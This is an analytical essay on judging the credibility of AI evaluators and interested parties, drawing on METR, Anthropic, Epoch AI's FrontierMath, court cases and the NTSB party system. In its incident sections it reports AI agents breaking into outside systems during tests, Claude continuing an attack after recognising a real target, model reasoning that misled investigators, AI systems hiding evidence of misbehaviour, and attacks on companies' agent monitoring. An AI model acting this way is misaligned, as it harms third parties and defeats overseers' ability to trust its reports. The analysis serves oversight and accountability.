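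Some evidence suggests that METR wasn't simply looking for alarming results. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that METR's team had not expected a large acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a member of METR's technical staff, had predicted that AI would make progress 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. A result that surprises the people who produced it is less likely to reflect their prior beliefs. The result also made METR's May criticism look better, since METR had faulted Anthropic for overlooking this kind of acceleration.

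Readers could also compare how METR treats Anthropic and its competitors. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Later in 2026, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring and also found several. These results don't suggest that METR favours Anthropic, but the two companies' systems and the testers' access may have differed too much for a close comparison. A better test would have METR's staff and outside experts grade similar risk reports with the companies' names removed.

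### The accusers' interests

Bass has interests too, since a Substack writer can gain readers from a viral accusation, and a shocking one will probably spread further than a careful one. But most of his case consists of claims about ownership and funding, which readers can check against tax filings, METR's list of supporters and Moskovitz's own statement. His interests are a reason to check those claims, but the results count for much more than anything about Bass.

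Sacks has more at stake. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* describes him as a venture capitalist who made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies and then shaped AI policy in the Trump administration. He has accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, which means influencing rules to benefit the company at its competitors' expense. A technology investor may profit from lighter regulation, and an official has political reasons to attack a company that opposes his policies.

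None of this makes Sacks wrong about METR. His point about METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff is partly correct, and readers can check it without trusting him. His interests matter more for his claim that Anthropic supports regulation to hurt competitors, because nobody outside Anthropic can observe its motives directly. Unless Sacks has seen evidence that others haven't, his word adds little, and his political and financial interests reduce its weight further.

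Sacks has used a similar argument about Anthropic's staff. MRC Free Speech America (2026), an advocacy site, reports that he drew attention to Biden administration AI officials who later joined Anthropic. Employment records can show whether they did, but not whether they favoured Anthropic while in government or whether Anthropic's policy arguments are bad.

Gizmodo answered Sacks with a *tu quoque*, joking that he was worried about regulatory capture but not his own. It is fair to ask whether he applies his standard consistently, but the answer doesn't help establish whether Anthropic is seeking regulatory capture, since both he and the company could be doing it.

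### Companies that criticise their rivals

On 12 September Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and in November METR reported that Anthropic was speeding up. This resembles Walton's example of the smoking parent. Amodei's argument that safety measures need time to catch up doesn't depend on how fast Anthropic moves, so METR's finding doesn't undermine it.

The inconsistency may also be smaller than it looks. Amodei wanted companies to coordinate, and someone can support a slowdown for everyone without believing that one company should slow down alone. Readers do have reason to doubt a promise from Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, because they would have to trust the company about its own future behaviour, and its recent behaviour is relevant evidence.

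Suppose Anthropic criticised OpenAI for failing to contain the agents that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI could reply that Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. If Anthropic claimed only that OpenAI's controls were inadequate, this reply would be irrelevant, because those controls failed regardless of what Claude did. Anthropic might even have learned from its own failures how such tests go wrong.

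The reply would be fair if Anthropic claimed to be the safer company, because Anthropic's own incidents would then be part of the evidence. It would also be fair if Anthropic wanted regulators to restrict OpenAI for a type of failure that Anthropic had also experienced. Readers would still need to compare how serious the incidents were and how quickly each company noticed them, since both companies can have incidents without being equally careless.

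Companies can also try to dismiss a reviewer's findings by pointing to the reviewer's own problems. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models, and that someone had later tried to probe its systems. It believes nobody reached sensitive information. Those incidents wouldn't justify dismissing the vulnerabilities METR helped find in OpenAI's monitoring, because OpenAI can test for those itself. But OpenAI could reasonably consider the incidents before giving METR confidential logs.

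## What a reviewer's own hidden failure or conflict shows

When a reviewer hides a mistake, the mistake suggests that its work is less accurate than readers thought, and hiding it suggests that the reviewer might mislead them again. Inaccuracy is a reason to doubt everything the reviewer reports, while dishonesty is mainly a reason to doubt the findings that serve its interests.

### Separating mistakes from concealment

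The example auditor with no conflict judges 90% of systems correctly, so its "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts each have a likelihood ratio of 9. Suppose readers learn that it has been using a faulty test and is right only 70% of the time. Both ratios fall to 70% divided by 30%, or about 2.3. A reader who starts at even odds ends up 70% confident in either verdict, instead of 90%.

Now suppose the auditor is as accurate as ever, but readers learn that it hid payments it received from the company. They raise their estimate of the chance that it is a rubber stamp from 10% to 50%. The likelihood ratio for a "safe" verdict falls from about 4.8 to 1.7. The ratio for an "unsafe" verdict stays at 9, because a rubber stamp never calls a system unsafe.

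An auditor that hid the faulty test could suffer both losses at once, as the last row shows.

| Accuracy when honest | Chance of a rubber stamp | Ratio of "safe" | Ratio of "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 9 | 9 |
| 70% | 0% | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 10% | 4.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 50% | 1.7 | 9 |
| 70% | 50% | 1.3 | 2.3 |

A dishonest auditor's criticism of a company keeps its weight only if the dishonesty favours the company. An auditor that invents measurements to save time might invent favourable or unfavourable ones, so its praise and its criticism both lose weight.

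### What silence shows about honesty

For an auditor's silence to raise the chance that it is a rubber stamp from 10% to 50%, a rubber stamp would have to be nine times as likely as an honest auditor to stay silent, because the odds must rise from 1 to 9 to 1 to 1. If a rubber stamp is only twice as likely to stay silent, the chance rises to 18%, and the likelihood ratio of a "safe" verdict falls from 4.8 to 3.5. How much silence counts against an auditor therefore depends on why it was silent.

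A reviewer that didn't disclose its own failure may not have known about it. Not knowing can be evidence of carelessness, if a competent reviewer would have noticed the failure, but it isn't evidence of dishonesty, because honest and dishonest reviewers are equally unable to disclose a failure they haven't noticed.

A reviewer may also know about a problem but have signed an agreement to keep it confidential. An honest reviewer would keep that agreement too, so readers can infer little from the silence itself. But the reviewer chose to sign, and it can often tell readers that a restriction exists without breaching the agreement.

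A reviewer's silence about a failure or conflict is concealment when the reviewer knew about it, was free to disclose it and had good reason to think that readers would want to know. Unless all three are true, readers should not make anything like the jump from 10% to 50%.

Four questions help to settle the size of the discount:

- Was the failure in the same kind of work as the finding? A team that misread transcripts last month may have misread them again, but a stolen laptop is poor evidence about how well it reads.
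- Did the reviewer have a duty to disclose the failure, and to whom? A reviewer might owe a company immediate notice of a data breach and owe the public nothing until it has fixed the hole.
- Who revealed it, and how late? A reviewer that reports an error nobody else would have found has given up a real chance to hide it. One that confesses after a journalist calls has not.
- Can anyone recheck the finding? If a second team rereads 60 randomly chosen transcripts and agrees with the reviewer about all of them, the reviewer has probably misread fewer than 5% of the whole set. That is worth more than any guess about its character.

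### How courts and a regulator treated hidden failures

American prosecutors have to tell the defence about facts that seriously damage a key witness's credibility. In *Giglio v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court reviewed John Giglio's conviction for passing forged money orders. The only witness linking him to the crime was Robert Taliento, a bank teller who had admitted his own part in it. One prosecutor had promised not to charge Taliento if he testified. A different prosecutor handled the trial, apparently without knowing about the promise, and the government told the jury that Taliento had not received one.

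The Court ordered a new trial. It held the prosecutors' office responsible for the missing information, whether the office had left it out through "negligence or design", because one prosecutor's promise counted as the government's. By the same reasoning, if one member of an AI evaluation team is negotiating a job with the developer, readers need to know, even if the colleagues who wrote the report had no idea.

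The Court decided only that jurors should have been able to take the promise into account. It did not decide that Taliento had lied about Giglio. A hidden fact leads to a new trial only if it could reasonably have affected the verdict, and the case against Giglio depended almost entirely on Taliento's testimony.

Massachusetts courts faced a worse problem with Annie Dookhan, a chemist at a state laboratory that tested suspected drugs. The Supreme Judicial Court's *Kevin Bridgeman & others vs. District Attorney for the Suffolk District* (2017) sets out what she confessed to and what the police found. For two or three years she had grouped samples that looked alike, tested a few and reported results for all of them. At least a few times she had turned a negative sample into a positive one. She had also forged a colleague's initials and falsified reports meant to show that a testing machine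 worked.

Her misconduct potentially affected more than 40,000 cases, and she said she might not be able to tell which samples she had tested properly, so even truthful testimony from her could not have settled most of them. The court therefore let defendants treat serious misconduct as proven if she had signed the drug certificate in their case.

This remedy was for an unusual situation, and the court kept it narrow. Defendants who had pleaded guilty still had to show a reasonable probability that they would have gone to trial if they had known about Dookhan's misconduct. Those who had pleaded before she signed the certificate could not use the rule, because her misconduct could not have influenced their plea.

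In January 2017 the court refused to cancel all the remaining convictions at once. Instead, it told prosecutors to drop every case they would not or could not retry. Three months later it announced 21,587 dismissals in *Supreme Judicial Court Dismisses Over 21,000 Cases Affected by the Breach* (2017). Many of Dookhan's certificates may well have been correct, but nobody could tell which ones.

If an AI reviewer admitted inventing some of its transcript readings but had no record of which ones, readers would be in the same position and would have to set aside the whole batch until someone reread the transcripts. Rechecking is less reliable if the reviewer could have altered the evidence. NACDL, an association of American defence lawyers, raised the possibility that Dookhan had corrupted the drug samples themselves.

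The state's Inspector General concluded that Dookhan was the only chemist at fault, but that the laboratory's directors had played down warnings from her colleagues. The directors' assurances that they supervised their staff properly lost credibility, but the other chemists' test results did not deserve the same suspicion as Dookhan's.

In the third case, an audit firm hid misconduct from its regulator. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, fined Ernst & Young $100 million in 2022. Almost 50 of the firm's audit staff had shared answers to the ethics part of the accountants' licensing exam between 2017 and 2021, and hundreds more had cheated on training courses, according to Bloomberg Tax's *EY Pays $100 Million SEC Fine Over CPA Ethics Exam Cheaters* (2022).

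The firm then misled the SEC about the cheating. CPA Practice Advisor's *EY Nailed With Record $100 Million Fine From the SEC* (2022) recounts that, the day before the firm replied to the SEC's inquiry, an employee reported receiving an answer key. Lawyers who knew of the tip still approved a reply saying that staff were not currently cheating. An internal investigation later confirmed the cheating, and senior lawyers discussed it with senior managers, but the firm did not correct its reply.

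The SEC treated the cheating and the withholding as separate problems. It required the firm to hire one consultant to review its ethics policies and another to find out why it had failed to correct the misleading reply (SEC, *Ernst & Young to Pay $100 Million Penalty for Employees Cheating*, 2022).

Readers can also weigh the cheating and the misleading reply separately. The cheating is a reason to doubt the training and integrity of the people who cheated. It is much weaker evidence against an audit by colleagues who passed honestly, and the SEC's announcement names no client whose accounts were wrong because of the cheating. The misleading reply involved lawyers and senior managers, so it is a reason to doubt what the firm says about itself, especially to regulators.

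### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI, announced a mathematics test called FrontierMath in November 2024. Its problems were new and unpublished, which was supposed to prevent AI models from learning the answers in training. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of them. Earlier models had solved less than 2%, as Fortune (2025) reported.

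OpenAI had paid for the test. Epoch AI first acknowledged this publicly around the o3 announcement, when it revised its paper to include a footnote thanking OpenAI for its "support". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, more than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems, and a post on the forum LessWrong said they did not know about OpenAI's involvement.

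After that post appeared in January 2025, Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said that the contract with OpenAI had prevented earlier disclosure. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still preparing.

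Epoch AI knew about the funding throughout, so it can't plead ignorance, but its silence had more than one cause:

- It needed OpenAI's permission to name OpenAI publicly. It asked before the November announcement and received permission only before the o3 announcement. This was confidentiality, although Epoch AI had accepted the restriction and went ahead with the announcement while it was still waiting.
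- The contract did not stop it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work. Many of them did not know, and Epoch AI conceded that it should have told them more systematically. Outsiders can't tell whether this was carelessness or concealment, but the contract is no excuse.
- In December it named OpenAI without explaining that OpenAI owned the problems and could see the solutions. Readers who saw only the word "support" could easily have assumed that the problems were still secret from every AI company.

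The last omission matters most for the o3 score because access to solutions could have helped OpenAI improve its result, even if it didn't train the model directly on them. The hidden conflict weakens claims that the test was independent and equally unfamiliar to every developer, but it isn't evidence that Epoch AI's mathematicians wrote bad problems.

If a model does much worse on the 50 problems with withheld solutions than on equally hard problems whose solutions OpenAI holds, access probably helped. But with only 50 problems, a model that can solve 25% of problems at that level would often score anywhere from 13% to 37% by chance. The comparison could therefore miss a small unfair advantage, though it could reveal a large one.

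Epoch AI's failure was closely related to the work it wanted readers to trust, and it gave its full explanation only after outsiders complained. Both facts justify giving meaningfully less weight to its assurances about who funds a test and who can see it. Its promise to publish sponsorship and data-access terms in future is useful mainly because readers can check whether Epoch AI keeps it.

### METR's security incidents

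On 31 August 2026, METR (2026) reported that one of its access keys was stolen in March and that its systems were attacked in May. In the first incident, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server through an app with AI-written code. A flaw in the app silently switched off its login check. An attacker found the server, asked one of the agents for its key and used the key to access publicly available models for three weeks.

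The use would have cost about $600,000, but the developer had given METR the credits for free. METR believes this was one reason it took so long to notice, because nobody was paying a bill and the key had no spending limit. METR was also accustomed to running large tests that produced odd error messages. It said nothing for those three weeks because it didn't know about the use, which reflects badly on its monitoring.

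When METR realised what had happened, it told the developer concerned and brought in a security firm to check its own investigation. The public learned of the theft about five months after it happened.

The May incident could have been more serious. While attackers were probing METR's systems, a bug in its public transcript viewer made unpublished test data accessible. The database was not supposed to hold any sensitive material, but METR had put some there by mistake. An independent researcher found the bug and reported it. METR had already taken the service offline during the attack and then restored it without noticing the bug.

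METR believes the attackers never found the exposed data. Readers mostly have to take its word for this, since the evidence is in its own logs. METR says it warned the developer after the March theft, but its account of the May exposure doesn't mention a similar warning at the time. Any company whose data was in the database had a much stronger claim to prompt notice than the public did.

Waiting to tell the public looks more like ordinary security practice than concealment. Describing a weakness before fixing it can help other attackers, and METR used the time to separate its public services from its internal systems. But a month before the theft, METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) had described its controls, including limits on which transcripts each researcher could see. Because of the delay, anyone who relied on that description over the summer did not know how well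 those controls had worked.

METR also showed the August account to several AI companies before publishing it and made what it calls minor wording changes in response. This is relevant to the account's credibility, though some checking by companies is reasonable when the account concerns their data.

These failures are a poor reason to question METR's judgment of whether a model is dangerous. They are most relevant to METR's reviews of how AI companies monitor their own agents, because METR itself missed three weeks of suspicious use. Even there, the companies can test the reported vulnerabilities themselves.

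In the same account, METR said an initial scan had found no sign that its own test agents had hacked outsiders. Anthropic's experience that summer is a reason to be cautious about initial scans.

### Anthropic's fourth incident and changed explanation

Anthropic began looking for break-ins by its own models on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents within a day. Anthropic notified the company that had built the tests and tried to reach the three victims on 27 July, then published the report on 30 July.

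The search missed a fourth incident. The AI agents Anthropic had used to find the relevant runs had overlooked a group of transcripts in which Claude could also reach the internet. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR to investigate. In one of the missing runs, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside system. Anthropic had dated the earliest incidents to April in its July report.

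Infosecurity Magazine dates the disclosure of the fourth incident to 9 September. Anthropic had found the missing transcripts between nine days and about five and a half weeks earlier, so it did not yet know about the incident when it stayed silent in July. It also ran a much wider search between finding the transcripts and disclosing the incident. That delay is too short to suggest concealment without other evidence.

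The mistake lowers the weight of Anthropic's claims to have found everything. If a search has a 95% chance of finding a remaining incident, a report of "nothing more" is 20 times as likely when no incident remains as when one does. If the chance is only 75%, the ratio falls to 4. Finding three incidents out of four is far too little data to measure how reliable the July search was, but readers who had assumed 95% should lower their estimate.

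Anthropic's second search covered about 481 million transcripts. A first stage picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but a search designed after those incidents came to light should be able to find them. Finding them again is weaker evidence that the search would catch an unfamiliar kind of break-in.

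Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. Someone had left the tests connected to the internet, and Claude, which had been told it was offline, supposedly believed the real systems were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

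The July explanation depended heavily on the models' written reasoning. Anthropic later reran parts of the transcripts with different evidence available to the model. Clearer evidence that the internet was real barely changed what Claude Mythos 5 did until that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed the same model individual outputs from the incident without their context. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, a post on a company blog, reports that the model then recognised 79% of them as coming from real systems. During the incident, it had done so for 1% of its actions.

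Anthropic now accepts that Claude's own statements did not justify such strong claims about what it believed. Anthropic explains that it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. But some of the contrary evidence was already in the July report, which described Claude Opus 4.7 continuing its attack after recognising that the target was real.

The first explanation was also the more comfortable one for Anthropic, since customers may worry less about a badly configured test than about a reckless model. Anthropic, examining its own product, might have accepted a favourable explanation too early without intending to deceive anyone. The error is a reason to discount Anthropic's quick interpretations of its models' motives, especially favourable ones, more than its counts of what the models did.

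Outsiders have been able to check a little. In *The recent Anthropic security incident* (2026), a journalist named Hakan describes how another researcher had independently identified the malicious software package that Mythos 5 uploaded to a public repository in one incident, and Anthropic has published the transcript. Outsiders cannot check the total of four incidents without access to the records. Anthropic has promised METR that access for an initial eight weeks, including transcripts from before and after the incidents. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR's November report on Anthropic's progress was a separate project.

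### Whether punishing admissions teaches reviewers to hide

Readers know about METR's stolen key and Anthropic's fourth incident because METR and Anthropic told them. If both lose trust as a result, other reviewers may keep quiet about their own failures.

The objection is serious. Suppose a hidden failure has a 20% chance of coming out. A reviewer that cares only about its reputation will admit the failure only if being caught hiding it would damage that reputation more than five times as much as admitting it. If readers punish both equally, hiding the failure does less damage on average.

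Treating silence as a clean record makes this worse. If 40 of 100 reviewers have had a serious failure and half of those have disclosed it, then 20 of the 80 silent reviewers, or one in four, are hiding one. A reader who switches from a reviewer with a disclosed failure to a silent one may be getting a worse reviewer who looks better only because they disclosed nothing.

Readers shouldn't ignore admitted failures either. If an auditor's test is right only 70% of the time, admitting this doesn't make the test more accurate. Readers should discount its findings as far as the error requires, until the auditor shows that it has fixed the test. Only concealment should also reduce their trust in the auditor's honesty. NACDL's brief in the Dookhan litigation argued that presuming misconduct in every affected case would deter future misconduct. That argument is strongest against people who falsify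 or hide evidence, and much weaker against those who report their own mistakes.

The SEC could have made this lesson clearer. It announced a single penalty for Ernst & Young's cheating and misleading reply, so other firms can't tell how much Ernst & Young would have saved by admitting the cheating at once.

Outside checks make honesty more attractive by raising the chance that a hidden failure will come out. If that chance is 50%, confessing is the better choice whenever being caught would do more than twice as much harm to the company. Anthropic found its fourth incident because it was preparing records for METR, and staying silent about something METR might find anyway would have been risky. The July admission deserves more credit for honesty than that disclosure, because the two victims Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins, so it might have avoided discovery by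 saying nothing. However, OpenAI's disclosure had already made people ask whether other companies had similar problems.

Anthropic described its July review as part of a "blameless postmortem culture", in which people focus on fixing what went wrong instead of finding someone to punish. That makes sense inside an organisation that wants its staff to report problems. Outside readers, however, have to decide how far to rely on the next report. If a reviewer has admitted the same mistake three times, readers should expect it to make the mistake again, even though each admission was honest.

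## How accident investigators judge interested witnesses and parties

Airlines and aircraft manufacturers help investigate crashes they may have caused. Under what it calls the party system, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, relies on them to establish what happened, then excludes them while it decides why it happened.

### Why investigators need interested experts

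A manufacturer knows things about its machine that nobody else does, such as how a part should behave and which faults have occurred before. The NTSB also has too few people to investigate without help. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, about 400 employees handle roughly 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, plus about 500 road, rail, waterway and pipeline accidents. A major crash can require more than 100 technical specialists from as many as a dozen parties, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual*.

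Safety is another reason to let a manufacturer see the evidence early, because it can then fix a fault or warn other operators long before the final report.

### How the party system works

An NTSB official called the investigator-in-charge chooses the parties. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) limits parties to people and organisations whose employees, activities or products were involved in the accident and who can provide qualified technical staff. After a plane crash, the parties might include the airline, the makers of the airframe and engines, and the pilots' union. Only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, has a right to take part. Under NTSB guidance, no one else can appeal against the Board's choice.

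The rules bar lawyers and anyone who represents insurers or people claiming compensation. Where possible, a company must send someone who was not directly involved in the accident, so an airline would not normally send the mechanic who last serviced the plane. The Board generally turns away executives without relevant expertise, and it almost never accepts outside consultants. These exclusions keep out people whose job is to win a lawsuit or protect the company's image, but the engineers who remain still work for a company with a stake in the result.

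Each representative signs the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, which forbids parties to withhold relevant information. Representatives also certify that they are not there to prepare for litigation. If a company reviews its own procedures because of the accident, it must tell the NTSB and hand over the findings.

The parties' experts then join working groups, each led by an NTSB investigator. According to an NTSB description of the process, pilots, for example, help the operations group, and a manufacturer's engineers help the groups that study the structure, systems and engines. The Board alone decides when and how anyone tests the evidence.

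Every member of a group signs its notes before leaving the site. A member who disagrees with something signs anyway and writes the objection into the notes. This makes it harder for a company to accept a measurement at the site and dispute it months later, once it has become damaging. The group's leader then drafts a factual report for the members to check, but doesn't need their agreement to finish it.

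The parties take no part in the analysis. According to a 2012 NTSB presentation, the Board does this stage alone because its neutrality matters for unbiased analysis. The experiment with forensic psychologists supports this division of labour, since allegiance had less effect on the test that required less judgment from the expert.

Each party can still argue its case in writing by proposing findings, a probable cause and safety recommendations, with copies to the other parties. These submissions go into the public docket, the Board's open file on the accident. The Board's five members then vote on the probable cause (NTSB 2024). They deliberate in public, and no party may interact with them during the meeting. Readers can therefore compare what a company asked for with what the Board decided, which they can't do when an AI company privately suggests changes to a reviewer's draft.

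### What happened when Tesla and Boeing broke the rules

Parties also agree not to publish evidence or theories about the accident during the investigation. Tesla and Boeing both broke this rule.

On 23 March 2018 a Tesla Model X using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, crashed near Mountain View, California, and killed its driver, Walter Huang. According to a letter from the NTSB (2018) to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, Tesla first broke the rules for parties to the investigation by releasing crash data. On 6 April the NTSB's chairman reminded Musk that the agency usually removes parties that do this, and Musk said that Tesla wanted to stay. Around 10 April Tesla issued a press statement that the NTSB considered incomplete and speculative about the cause. The NTSB removed Tesla as a party the next day.

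Tesla presented its departure from the NTSB investigation as its own decision. Korosec (2018), in *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation*, reported that the company had withdrawn to pre-empt its removal.

Tesla's statement had blamed Huang for not paying attention to the road. The NTSB later found that Autopilot's limitations had led it to steer the car into the area between a highway and an exit, and that Huang was distracted and did not respond. Tesla was right about Huang, but its statement left out Autopilot's role, which was damaging to the company. The ban on public comment is meant to stop parties from spreading incomplete accounts like this before the Board finishes its investigation.

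The Board punished Tesla for breaking an agreement, but did not conclude that Tesla's engineers had supplied false evidence. It planned to keep working with Tesla on two other investigations, a crash near Culver City and a battery fire near Lake Forest.

The NTSB gave Boeing a different penalty. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a Boeing 737 Max 9 in Portland, Oregon. That June a Boeing executive gave journalists unpublished details of the investigation and suggested possible causes. According to the NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024), Boeing remained a party but lost access to the information the investigation was producing. The Board also said it would subpoena Boeing to appear at an August hearing, where Boeing would be the only party not allowed to question other participants.

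The NTSB objected that Boeing had portrayed the inquiry as a search for the person responsible for the door plug, when the Board was looking for causes rather than someone to blame. Boeing would probably have preferred the cause to be one careless worker rather than a weakness in how it built planes.

Losing party privileges is the main deterrent, because in 2022 the regulations capped the Board's civil penalties at $1,850. The Board can punish a party and still get the evidence it needs, because it can subpoena records and ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. AI reviewers have no such power, so a company in a dispute with a reviewer can end the reviewer's access.

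### RAND's criticism and the Board's defence

Withholding evidence is much harder to detect than Tesla's and Boeing's public rule-breaking, which the Board was bound to notice. In the investigation of TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747 that exploded off Long Island in 1996, Boeing did not hand over an earlier study of the centre fuel tank in military 747s. The Board later concluded that an explosion in Flight 800's centre fuel tank had destroyed the plane.

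Jim Hall, the Board's chairman at the time, asked the research institute RAND to review the party system. In *Remarks of Jim Hall, Chairman*, he explained that several difficult investigations, including TWA 800, had put the Board under new strain and that he wanted the public to keep trusting the Board's independence.

In Salon (1999), defenders said the findings came out balanced because every party had a conflict of interest. Critics replied that the Board relied on potential defendants for key information and did too little to make them disclose evidence against themselves.

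Opposed interests can help an investigation because each party has a reason to find evidence that the other would prefer to overlook. After American Airlines Flight 587 crashed in New York in 2001, Airbus, which built the plane, blamed the airline's pilot training, while American Airlines blamed the plane's sensitive rudder controls. The Board decided that the first officer had used the rudder pedals too forcefully and listed both the rudder design and the airline's training among the contributing factors.

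Opposed interests among the parties protect an investigation much less when every party would benefit from the same omission. For example, an airline and a manufacturer might both prefer a report that doesn't call for expensive changes to a whole fleet, so their agreement that the changes are unnecessary would be weak evidence.

In the RAND study *Safety in the Skies*, Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000) concluded that the party system worked well in most circumstances, but warned that its inherent conflicts of interest could damage an investigation's integrity, or appear to. They recommended strengthening the system and criticised the Board's lack of training, equipment and facilities. Those shortages make conflicts more dangerous, because investigators with little expertise of their own are less likely to notice what a manufacturer has left out.

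The Board kept the system, which it defends in its guidance for parties as the most effective way to investigate major transport accidents. Its main protection against bias is still to do the analysis alone. This deals with the risk that a company will slant the interpretation, but it doesn't help when evidence is missing, such as a study that nobody has handed over.

The argument continued after RAND's report. The Congressional Research Service (2006) reported that some experts wanted the NTSB to make more use of government laboratories and universities. It also described concerns that companies were lobbying NTSB officials over the scope and wording of findings. Outside scientists could test a manufacturer's claims and suggest which documents to request, though they would still need the manufacturer's records.

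### Annex 13 and the protection of witnesses

Most countries investigate air accidents under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) maintains. The country where an accident happens is responsible for investigating it, and countries with a link to the aircraft, such as the one that built it, can send representatives. When an American-built airliner crashes abroad, the NTSB represents the United States, and any company engineers it appoints as advisers work under its direction.

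Annex 13 requires the investigating authority to be independent of aviation regulators and anyone else who could interfere with its objectivity, and gives it control over its own inquiry. A regulator may have approved the faulty part or missed the warning signs. The FAA can therefore help collect evidence in an NTSB investigation but does not take part in determining the probable cause.

Under Annex 13, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents. Courts and regulators must deal with blame and liability in separate proceedings. This gives witnesses less reason to hide their mistakes. Anthropic's "blameless" reviews do much the same for staff, but an outside authority runs an Annex 13 investigation.

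Witnesses might still keep quiet if prosecutors could easily obtain what they said. Annex 13 therefore restricts the use of witness statements and cockpit recordings for purposes other than the investigation. A country can still release them if the competent authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to this and future investigations.

The United States is more open. Anyone can object to the release of an interview summary or transcript, but the NTSB will withhold it only if a legal exemption applies and publication would not be in the public interest. American law instead protects investigations by barring litigants from using NTSB reports as evidence in damages suits.

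An employer can also pressure a witness. The NTSB allows each witness to bring one representative, who may be a lawyer but may not add to the witness's testimony or argue for the employer's interests. An investigator can remove a representative who does either. Staff at an AI company might need similar protection, given the dispute over why OpenAI dismissed three employees in October.

### How investigators check testimony

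A witness's interests matter less when investigators can check the testimony against other evidence. Physical records are usually the best test. If a pilot says the engines failed, the flight data recorder should show a loss of power. When testimony and records disagree, investigators also have to consider whether the instrument was faulty.

After Flight 587 crashed, the NTSB summarised 349 eyewitness accounts. About half the witnesses reported seeing a fire while the plane was in the air. But the flight recorder and the wreckage showed that the tail fin had broken off before any fire, so fire could not have caused the break-up. Even accurate accounts of a fire could have misled anyone who assumed it was the cause.

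Comparing witnesses' accounts is also useful. In the Flight 587 accounts, 18% of witnesses said the plane turned right and 18% said it turned left. They had no obvious reason to lie, which shows that people without a stake can be badly wrong. Agreement between witnesses counts for more if they gave their accounts before talking to each other or watching the news.

Investigators also ask whether a witness could have seen what they describe. Distance, light, viewing angle and what made the person look up all matter. Sound takes about 47 seconds to travel ten miles, so someone at that distance who looks up on hearing an explosion sees only what happened afterwards. An interested witness with a clear view may be more useful than a neutral one who saw only the end.

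Investigators should treat an AI agent's written reasoning as testimony. It may explain why the agent acted, but it can mislead them, as Anthropic found with the Claude break-ins. Server logs are closer to flight recorder data, if the agent can't alter them. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour and argued that developers should protect their monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure.

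### Grading the source and the information separately

Intelligence analysts at NATO and elsewhere use the Admiralty code to record doubts about a source without automatically rejecting what it reports. The code gives each report a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the information.

| Source | Meaning | Information | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
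| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

Confirmed information from an unreliable source would be graded E1, and an improbable report from a usually reliable source would be graded B5. An F or a 6 means only that the analyst has no basis for a judgment, although readers can easily mistake either for the worst grade. OpenAI's claim that it had patched the weaknesses in its monitoring might deserve a 6 from someone who can't test the patches, whatever letter that person gives OpenAI.

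People often blend the two grades. In a 1968 study for the US Army, Baker, McKendry and Mace found that the grades tended to match, with B2 a common combination. In a 1975 experiment, Samet found that many army officers did not treat the grades as independent when they judged whether a report was true.

Reliable sources tend to supply accurate information, so a source and its information can reasonably receive matching grades. But if an analyst grades the information highly only because the source is reliable, a reader who treats the two grades as separate evidence counts the source's record twice. Suppose that record justifies a likelihood ratio of 3, which would raise the reader's confidence in a claim from 50% to 75%. Applying the same ratio again for the information's grade would raise it to 90%, with no new evidence about the claim.

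A single letter grade also can't show which way a source is biased. An auditor suspected of favouring the company that pays it might deserve a D when its findings favour the company and a B when they're critical. Readers of AI reviews would do better to grade the source separately for each important finding.

### AI incidents and METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

No American agency can investigate an AI incident the way the NTSB investigates a crash. An aircraft operator must preserve the wreckage and records until the NTSB takes custody of them or releases them. METR and Redwood saw OpenAI's records of the July attack only by invitation. The terms of their access led critics to compare the review unfavourably with an air-crash inquiry.

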